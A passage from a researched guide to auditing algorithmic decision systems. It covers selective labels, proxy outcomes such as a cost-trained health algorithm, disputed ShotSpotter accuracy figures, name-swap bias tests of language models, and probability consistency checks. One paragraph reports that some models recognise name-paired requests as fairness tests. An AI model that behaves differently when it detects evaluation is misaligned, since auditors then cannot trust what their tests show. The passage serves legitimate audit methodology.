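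Even with fresh cases, the chance of at least one false alarm was far above 5%, because testing several clusters raises the risk just as testing several claims does. The Bonferroni correction, which for five clusters means testing each at the 1% level, kept that chance to 5% or less but made real differences harder to detect. The hiring example has too few applicants for the corrected test to work well. Setting aside 200 applicants and dividing them evenly into five clusters leaves 40 in each, and a cluster's selection rate would have to differ from everyone else's by about 23 percentage points to be significant.

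A significant cluster still needs interpretation, so Algorithm Audit puts such results to a panel of experts. Its *unsupervised bias detection* describes a case in which the panel reviewed a system for detecting disinformation and judged that the differences could be justified under certain conditions.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Privacy cost | Permission needed | What the auditor can conclude |
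|---|---|---|---|
| Surname and address | The auditor handles names and addresses and creates an estimate of each person's race | In the EU, probably a legal basis for handling data on ethnicity | A range for the gap, often too wide to show which group does worse |
| Statistics office | The office handles identifiable records, but the auditor sees only rounded totals | The office's agreement and a lawful way to send it the records | The gap itself, for groups that the register covers |
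| Clustering | Nobody learns or guesses anyone's group | Access to the auditee's records | Which kinds of people the system treats worse, but not their protected group |

Linkage gives by far the strongest evidence, but Holstege and colleagues report that private organisations can't request these statistics. The employer in the hiring example therefore can't use it. A public body could first use clustering to decide which totals to request.

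New York City bans the use of inferred demographic data in its hiring audits. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, while the AI Act allows some use of it where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues say it remains uncertain how the two laws fit together.

### Whether auditors should infer race at all

Some people withhold their race because they fear discrimination, as Kallus and colleagues note about patients. An auditor who infers it anyway overrides that choice and creates a file of racial guesses that somebody could steal or misuse. The guesses will often be wrong for people who have married, been adopted or moved into a community where their surname is unusual.

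Defenders of inference can reply that an audit doesn't need to label anybody. With weighting, the auditor adds up probabilities, publishes rates for whole groups and can then delete the individual estimates. US rules let regulators use inferred race to check lenders but bar lenders from using it to decide on loans. Refusing to measure race can also do harm. The disparity at DUO went unnoticed for more than ten years while the formula used only apparently neutral characteristics.

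This addresses the worry about misuse better than the one about consent, because people who declined to state their race are still included in the calculation. It also depends on the audit producing something worth knowing. If the range is likely to run from a large gap against one group to a large gap against the other, the auditor would intrude on people's privacy without learning anything useful. An auditor can check this beforehand by calculating the range from counts of decisions by neighbourhood, without seeing any names.

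## Measuring accuracy when outcomes are known only for some people

An auditor can't determine from selection rates alone whether the hiring tool picks the right people. The auditor also needs outcome labels, but the employer has them only for applicants it interviewed. Banks and courts have similarly selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from research on medical testing, child welfare, policing and wildlife conservation.

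Accuracy measured on the accepted cases may not hold for everyone. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 600, and 95% of its borrowers repay. The people it refused had lower scores, so they would probably have repaid less often.

Comparing people with similar records doesn't necessarily fix this. A judge may release a defendant with a long criminal record because an employer came to court to vouch for him. The file shows the record but not the employer. If defendants released for such reasons mostly behave well, an auditor working from the files will conclude that people with long records are safe to release, when that may be true only of those with someone to vouch for them.

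Missing outcomes can become a bigger problem when a system learns from its own decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an artificial example in which a model accepts only people with one characteristic, all of whom have good outcomes. If the developer retrains the model on those people alone, the best fit is always the most extreme setting available, and the new data never include anyone whose outcome could show that the model is wrong.

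### What the employer can and can't calculate

Suppose the employer in the hiring example interviews all 466 applicants whom the tool advanced and finds that 326 are qualified. Precision is 326/466, or 70%. If *q* of the 534 rejected applicants were also qualified, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{326}{326+q}$$

The employer doesn't know *q*. If none of the rejected applicants were qualified, recall is 100%. If all of them were, it is 326/860, or 38%. Overall accuracy could be anything from 33% to 86%.

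More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range of possible recall values. If the employer screened 10,000 applicants and the results fell in the same proportions, it would have outcomes for 4,660 people instead of 466, but recall could still be anything from 38% to 100%.

Suppose the auditor picks 54 of the 534 rejected applicants at random, the employer interviews them, and 16 turn out to be qualified. That is 30%, which suggests that about 158 of all the rejected applicants were qualified and that recall is about 67% (326/484). The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 17% to 42% for the share qualified, or between 93 and 223 qualified people among the rejected, which puts recall between 59% and 78%.

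The 54 interviews with rejected applicants made it possible to estimate the share of qualified applicants the tool advances, which thousands of interviews with advanced applicants could not do. The whole interval for that share is below 80%, so the interviews are also enough to reject a claim that the tool advances at least 80% of qualified applicants. Interviewing 200 rejected applicants, if the same share were qualified, would narrow the interval to between 63% and 72%.

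The 54 must be a random sample. The employer may already have interviewed a few rejected applicants because a recruiter liked their CVs, but those applicants are probably better than the rest. The interviewers also shouldn't know whom the tool rejected, so it is best to mix the 54 in with other candidates. Some of the 54 will have found other jobs. If 10 of them don't come and 16 of the other 44 are qualified, the share qualified among the 54 could be anywhere from 30% to 48%. Recall could then be from 56% to 67%, even before accounting for sampling error.

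A sample of 54 would include about 25 people recorded as group A and 18 recorded as group B, far too few to check whether recall differs between the groups by more than 5 percentage points.

The auditor can interview some groups of rejected applicants at a higher rate than others. If applicants just below the cut-off are of most interest, the auditor can interview one in five of them and one in twenty of the rest, then count each interviewed applicant in the first group as 5 people and each in the second as 20. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a way to choose which missing outcomes to collect when estimating how bad the worst cases are. It ranks them by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it.

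### When nobody can accept people at random

An interview costs little, but to measure recall, a bank would have to lend to a random sample of people it expects to default and absorb the losses. Some lenders may accept those losses to learn how many good customers they turn away.

Employers can also go further than interviews. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers.

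A court can't release people at random when it believes some of them are dangerous. Medicine has even harder cases. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that which outcomes are missing depends on the same judgements that a prediction model is meant to support, and perhaps on things doctors noticed at the bedside and didn't record. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses for the others.

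### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so which judge a defendant gets is partly a matter of chance. Some judges release many more people than others, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) used these outcomes to compare algorithms with judges, through a method called contraction.

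Suppose that before an employer bought its hiring tool, two recruiters each received 500 randomly assigned applications. The lenient recruiter interviewed 300 people and found 190 qualified. The strict recruiter interviewed 200 and found 130 qualified.

1. The auditor runs the tool on the lenient recruiter's 300 interviewees, whose results are all known.
2. The auditor removes the 100 with the lowest scores, which leaves 200, the same number that the strict recruiter interviewed.
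3. The auditor counts the qualified people among those 200. Suppose there are 150.

The tool found 150 qualified people, and the strict recruiter found 130. Because applications were assigned at random, both piles of 500 should have contained about the same number of qualified people. The tool's recall is therefore about 15% higher than the strict recruiter's, apart from sampling error, although the auditor doesn't know either figure. The lenient recruiter's pile had between 190 and 390 qualified people, which narrows the bounds on the tool's recall to 38% and 79%.

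The method gives no information about the 200 people whom even the lenient recruiter rejected. If the tool would have put 30 of them in its top 200, the auditor has tested the tool and the lenient recruiter together, which may perform better or worse than the tool alone. The method also needs a lenient decision-maker with plenty of cases, and it fails if cases aren't assigned at random, for example because a senior judge takes the difficult ones. It can't be used for the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example, since one tool screened them all with one cut-off.

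*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City. In its simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court. Judges may also have been trying to prevent other things, such as violence, and an algorithm that predicts missed hearings better than judges do may not predict those other outcomes better.

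Subtracting one recruiter's results from another's is a riskier use of the same data. The lenient recruiter interviewed 100 more people than the strict one and found 60 more who were qualified. An auditor can conclude that 60% of the borderline applicants are qualified only by assuming that the lenient recruiter would have interviewed everyone the strict one did. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example where subtraction goes badly wrong. Three judges each decide 1,000 cases, in which 600 people were negligent and 400 were not. The first judge holds 59% of them liable and the third holds 51%, a difference of 80 people, so the first looks slightly stricter. In fact, the first judge held 240 more of the negligent people liable and 160 fewer of the others. An auditor who ranks the judges by strictness would miss that they differ mainly in how often they are right.

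### Making assumptions about the rejected cases

Without a random sample or a set of lenient decision-makers, the auditor has to assume something about the people who were rejected. The usual assumption, called "missing at random", is that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of a good outcome. The auditor can then predict the missing outcomes from the known ones, or give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines both methods in a "doubly robust" estimate, which is right in large samples if either the prediction or the weighting is right.

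These corrections also need overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only with both assumptions. When the decision-maker may have seen something that isn't in the data, the paper reports a range for certain measures of error.

Human and automated decisions tend to create different problems for auditors. A judge may release at least a few defendants of almost every kind, so there is overlap between those released and those detained, but the judge also sees things that the file leaves out. A fully automated tool uses only its inputs, which an auditor can record, but if it rejects everyone who scores below 60, there are no outcomes for people below that score. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence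 of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. They suggest filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they consistently reject good applicants from one group, the filled-in labels will reproduce that discrimination.

It is more honest to assume less and report a range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the auditor say how different the rejected people could be. If $\mu_1(x)$ is the share of good outcomes among accepted people with characteristics *x*, and $\mu_0(x)$ is the share there would have been among similar people who were rejected, the auditor can assume that

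$$\underline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x) \le \mu_0(x) \le \overline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x)$$

and calculate the highest and lowest error rates that fit. Setting both limits to 1 brings back the missing-at-random assumption.

The table shows what various assumptions would do for the hiring tool, with the random sample for comparison.

| What the auditor assumes or knows | Qualified people among the 534 rejected | Recall |
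|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 534 | 38% to 100% |
| Rejected applicants are no likelier to be qualified than advanced ones | 0 to 374 | 47% to 100% |
| They are no likelier to be qualified than people just above the cut-off, half of whom were | 0 to 267 | 55% to 100% |
| The trend among advanced applicants suggests that 40% of the rejected were qualified, and the truth is between half of that and all of it | 107 to 214 | 60% to 75% |
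| 16 of a random 54 were qualified | 93 to 223 | 59% to 78% |

The only assumption in the second row is that the tool is no worse than picking at random, which narrows the range very little. The fourth row gives a slightly narrower range than the random sample, but the auditor had to extend a trend beyond the available data and choose the limits, and different limits would give a different result. The interval in the last row doesn't depend on whether the tool works.

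An auditor who has to rely on assumptions can at least report the point at which the verdict changes. The tool's recall falls below 80% if more than 81 of the rejected applicants (about 15%) were qualified. A recruiter who knows the job may be able to judge whether that is likely.

Knowing more about how people were selected also helps. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates how large a medical model's error could be for patients who were not selected. Using more of the variables that influenced selection improved the estimates, though they were still good with only one.

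Ranges can support firm conclusions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's finding that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct by defendants. The exact share is unknown because some outcomes are missing, but it can't be below 20%.

### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Records often contain only a proxy for the outcome of interest, such as arrests instead of crimes. The discussion so far has assumed that they contain the outcome itself.

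In the best-known case, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

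The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had worse access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above a cutoff. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

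The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions. When the developer and the researchers changed the algorithm's target to a mix of health and cost, that excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In a letter, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate.

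Obermeyer and colleagues could find this only because they had the patients' medical records as well as their bills. An auditor should ask what a model was trained to predict and then look for a second record closer to what the buyer wants. In the hiring example, "qualified" means that an interviewer judged the applicant qualified. If interviewers underrate people from group B, both the tool and the audit could repeat the error. Later performance ratings would be a useful check, although managers can share the interviewers' prejudices.

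*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when it is trained on a proxy, such as arrests in place of crime. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a person's address helps to predict arrest even if it has little to do with crime. A model that uses the address can therefore score better against arrest records while predicting crime less accurately.

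### ShotSpotter and errors that someone has to report

ShotSpotter is a system of microphones that American police departments use to detect gunfire. Software flags possible gunshots, and an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, listens to them. If the employee agrees, police get an alert within about a minute. Often no one can establish afterwards whether an alert was right.

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and paid a consultancy, Edgeworth Economics, to check. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy at 97.63% in 2022 and 97.69% for the previous three years. It counted 0.36% of the 270,367 alerts sent in 2022, or roughly 970, as false. But an alert counted as false only if the police department complained and SoundThinking agreed after reviewing the complaint. If officers found nothing and the department didn't complain, the alert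 counted as correct.

Edgeworth knew that some departments rarely complain, and checked whether this affected measured accuracy. It removed the departments that reported the fewest problems. Separately, it assumed that they had complained as often as the department at the 10th percentile and that every extra complaint was justified. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases. However, a department at the 10th percentile also rarely complains, so these checks would reveal a few unusually quiet departments but not a general habit of letting false alerts go unreported.

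Government auditors used police records instead and got very different figures. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and recorded a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Another 8,346 alerts had no result on file. The share is 10.9% if those alerts are excluded, and would be 26% if all of them had been gun crimes.

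The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police confirmed 8% to 20% of gunshot alerts as shootings in the months sampled. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%), and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings.

The city's contract measured something else again. It required SoundThinking to score at least 90% on

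$$\frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts} + \text{missed shootings} + \text{shootings dismissed as other sounds}}$$

False alerts raise this score. In January 2022, Manhattan had 102 alerts, 18 missed shootings and 2 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 84%. If fireworks had set off 100 more alerts, the score would have risen to 91% and met the target.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | An alert after which police find nothing |
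|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth, 0.36% false alerts | Alerts that a client reported as false and the vendor accepted were false | All alerts | Correct, unless the client complains |
| New York contract, 90% target | All alerts | All alerts, plus shootings that produced none | Correct |
| Chicago Inspector General, 9.1% | Alerts after which police recorded a likely gun crime | All alerts that police responded to | No evidence of gun crime |
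| New York City Comptroller, 13% in June 2023 | Alerts that police confirmed as shootings | All alerts that month | Unconfirmed |

SoundThinking (2024) objected strongly to the Comptroller's figures, arguing that a lack of evidence doesn't show that no shots were fired. It said that revolvers don't eject shell casings, people who fire from cars leave the casings in the car, and others pick them up. It added that witnesses often refuse to talk, cameras miss things, and most gunfire in New York never leads to a 911 call. The company enclosed recordings that it described as obvious gunfire, from incidents that police had not confirmed. The police department sided with the company and said that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it doesn't track how many.

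The company is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded only that alerts rarely led to documented evidence of gun crime, and its count includes illegal gun possession and all homicides, not just shootings. But if police often can't tell whether anyone fired a gun, they can't report the false alerts either, which weakens the company's own figure just as much. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* nevertheless cites Edgeworth's result as an independent finding, without mentioning who paid for it. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that the methods behind the 97% figure lack reasonable scientific rigour.

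The June 2023 records show that between 13% and 95% of alerts were real, depending on whether none or all of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. Even 95% is well below the 99.6% implied by Edgeworth's figure for false alerts. Gunfire may be harder to detect in New York than in other cities, or the city's officers may have been wrong about some of the 47 alerts they judged unfounded. Police may also reject many alerts without telling the vendor.

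Evidence on how much gunfire goes unreported won't narrow the range much. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution estimate of 88%, which came from comparing 911 calls with ShotSpotter alerts and is too high if some of the alerts were fireworks. In the Comptroller's data, only 27% of confirmed shootings had no 911 call, but that figure is probably too low because a 911 call was one way to confirm a shooting.

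If police found evidence about as often after alerts from a gunshot detection system as after 911 calls about gunfire, that would suggest that real shots often leave no trace. Evaluators of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina, couldn't make this comparison because the data didn't show whether police had verified the reported gunshots, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*.

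CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026) reports that Chicago, which stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago, is revising its plan to test gunshot detectors. A city testing detectors could fire shots and set off fireworks without telling the vendor when, then measure how often the system misses the shots or reports the fireworks as gunfire. To learn what share of alerts outside these tests are gunfire, police would also have to investigate a random sample of them much more thoroughly than usual. A city can write that into the contract before it buys a system.

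## Testing with paired and related inputs

An auditor who can't tell whether an applicant is qualified can still test a hiring tool by submitting the same application under two different names. The tool should make the same decision both times. If it advances one and rejects the other, the auditor can tell that one decision is wrong without knowing which.

The same reasoning works when two answers should differ in a known direction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the cup.

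Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, and Meta, NASA and Google have used it, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). Someone has to write each rule only once, and a program can then generate as many tests as the auditor can run. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 rules.

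### How much error a disagreement proves

The data request for the hiring tool included 4,000 test submissions. Suppose the auditor uses 2,000 of them to submit each of the 1,000 applications twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B, and the tool gives different answers for 120 of the 1,000 pairs. Each of those pairs contains a wrong answer, so the error rate is at least 120 out of 2,000, or 6%.

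In each of the other 880 pairs, the tool could be right both times or wrong both times. If it were wrong in all of them, its error rate would be 94% (1,880 out of 2,000). The test therefore gives no useful upper limit on the error rate. For example, it would find no errors in a tool that rejected everybody, because that tool would give the same answer both times in every pair.

The 6% also applies only to the test submissions. Each applicant sent only one version, so all 120 wrong answers could be on the versions that nobody sent.

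To find out whether the tool favours one group, the auditor has to look at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the tool advanced 70 applications only under the group A name and 50 only under the group B name, a gap of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that disagree, gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|70-50|-1)^2}{120} \approx 3.0$$

where *b* and *c* are the two counts. The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. So the auditor has proved an error rate of at least 6% without showing that the tool favours either group.

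The auditor should also resubmit 1,000 of the applications unchanged. If about 120 of those answers change too, the tool is partly random and the names probably made little difference, though the inconsistent answers are still errors.

### Job applications under different names

The best-known test of this kind measured discrimination by employers, not by AI systems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, to which they had randomly assigned white- or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks for interviews. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that a better résumé brought 30% more callbacks for white-sounding names but a far smaller increase for Black-sounding ones.

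*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied a similar test to 14 language models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair were identical except for the name, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. The table shows five of the models, and its last column applies the arithmetic above to the published counts.

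| Model | Yes to the white name only | Yes to the Black name only | Gap in favour of white names (points) | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 7.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 3.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 1.1% |

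GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that developers' later training shifted the models' preferences. That may be right, but with only one model from 2023, it is hard to tell whether others from that time behaved the same way.

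A model can show a small average gap and still treat the two inputs in a pair differently. GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither race on average, but it gave conflicting answers on more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models scored Black names 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092.

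The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about 1 percentage point in the larger study. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, and a 1-point gap in one of them would move the average by only 0.2 points. Their study also used just 12 basic profiles in each field.

The results on gender conflict more sharply. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate each candidate's salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, in the role of either an ordinary or a senior recruiter. In the ordinary recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for men. But when Gao, Jiang and Yan had the same model choose whom to interview, it selected women 1.85 points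 more often than men.

The studies used different résumés and different cues, so the type of decision may not be the whole explanation. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on published results for the language model inside a hiring product. The auditor has to test the product itself on the decision the employer uses it for.

### Consistency checks

The auditor can also use the rules of probability to test pairs of answers. The probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't must sum to 100%. If a model gives a 50% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and a 70% chance that they won't, the two answers sum to 120%, so their combined error is at least 20 percentage points.

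Fluri and colleagues introduced such checks to evaluate models whose answers people can't grade, either because nobody knows the truth yet or because the model is better at the task than any human. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about the future. GPT-3.5-turbo missed the sum by more than 20 points on 53% of pairs, and GPT-4 missed it by that much on 11%. When they reworded a question, the forecasts differed by more than 20 points for 31% of questions with GPT-3.5-turbo and 13% with GPT-4. Randomness explained less than a fifth of these large differences.

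They also found errors in GPT-3.5-turbo's bail decisions. They gave the model the records of 1,560 suspects, along with better and worse versions of each record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Another experiment supports Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. Fluri and colleagues reworded single facts in human rights cases and gave them to a model that predicted whether a court would find a violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the prediction. They could identify the fact the model weighted most only by looking inside it, and rewording that fact reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

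Later models still failed simple checks for a while. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks. The paper counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes chances of 50% and 60%.

The best recent models pass these tests. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and their probabilities for a set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of one. Smaller models can still do poorly. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured an average violation of 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B when the model stated its probabilities in words, and 0.293 when the researchers read them from the likelihood of its first token.

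Potash also used a harder rule:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one example, a newspaper that may be careful or careless reports that a factory won't close. Given its track record, the newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Testers ask the AI system for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and check whether the answers are consistent.

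GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 points of consistency on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Within each model, the most inconsistent answers were on average two to five times as far from the truth as the consistent ones. An auditor whose experts can check only a few answers could start with the most inconsistent ones, though that sample wouldn't show how common mistakes are overall.

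A model's verdicts should also stay the same when a prompt is reworded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' writing, giving each the same items under two differently worded instructions and repeating the original instruction to measure random variation. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, rewording cut agreement by 18 points more than repetition did. On three other tasks, the extra drop was 3 to 6 points. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), by contrast, rewording medical dilemmas changed fewer than 9% of three leading models' decisions, a rate that wasn't distinguishable from the 3% that changed on repetition.

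Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Using a second model as a checker doesn't solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes two models that each judge 100 pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true statement, so anyone can see the mistake from the contradiction. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false statement, and its answer looks just like a correct one. A model trained to be consistent mostly makes this second kind of mistake.

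### How paired tests go wrong

The paired versions often differ in more than the auditor intended. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, male résumés contained words such as "decisive" and female résumés contained words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. The researchers made this wording the same for both sexes on 300 résumés. The man's name, title and pronouns alone still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior recruiter. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

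Mistakes in constructing paired inputs can be much harder to spot. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the Black names were on weaker applications, so rewording the instructions at first seemed to bias the models against Black applicants. The effect vanished when both groups had the same applications. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a model had to change its answer to remain consistent.

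Comparing many groups at once can also make noise look like a disparity. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) scored the same profiles under names from six groups. In an early draft, they found that the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical runs, and took this for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random scores averages 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was noise.

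Names also signal more than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names, but Morla and colleagues argue that no test based on names can fully separate race from class and familiarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the same point: "A name rarely points to one clean attribute." If the hiring tool rejects more people under group B names, the auditor can report that the names changed the outcome, but not that race was the reason.

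Changing the name also leaves the rest of the application unchanged. The hiring tool could pass this test perfectly and still have its 8-point gap in selection rates, because applicants from the two groups may have different schools, addresses or work histories.

Models may treat artificial applications differently from real ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan told the models the employer, job title and location, but not what the job involved. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

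Some models also detect the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names and asked them to rank the candidates. The models always ranked them as tied. When asked later what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect that the applications were otherwise the same. Either way, the side-by-side test gave no information about how the models would rank people in practice.

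Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing strong and weak applications and rotating the names among them, so that no single request contained an obvious pair. An auditor of the hiring tool could similarly submit the two versions of each application on different days, among ordinary applications.

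## Estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample

Paired tests can prove that a system makes mistakes, but they can't show how often it is right. To estimate that, somebody has to mark a sample of its outputs, as the interviewers did with the 54 rejected applicants. This is easier when an expert can tell whether an output is right by reading it. Suppose an insurer uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies and has 10,200 answers on file that nobody has checked.

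### Creating the labels

The simplest approach is to label a random sample of answers. With 200 labelled answers, the auditor can estimate accuracy to within about 5 or 6 percentage points.

If the worst mistakes probably concern a rare type of question, the auditor can sample that type more heavily, as with the applicants just below the cut-off. The overall estimate then weights the accuracy $\hat p_h$ of each type, or stratum, by its share $W_h$ of all the answers:

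$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

The weights can change an accuracy estimate a great deal. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five language models answer questions from German medical flashcards. They chose 3,800 questions for physicians to mark and limited the easier ones to 20% of the sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92.5% of the easier questions right and 59.2% of the others, or 66% overall. If half of all the flashcards had been easier ones, its accuracy on the full set would have been about 76%.

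The auditor should write the marking rules before anyone sees the answers. Philipp and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was medically accurate, sufficiently complete and free of false statements, and as incorrect if it was too vague to judge. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. For the insurer's chatbot, the rules would have to cover cases such as an accurate answer that leaves out a deadline.

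Several experts should then mark the answers independently. In the German study, ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians marked the answers to each remaining question, and another voted if they disagreed.

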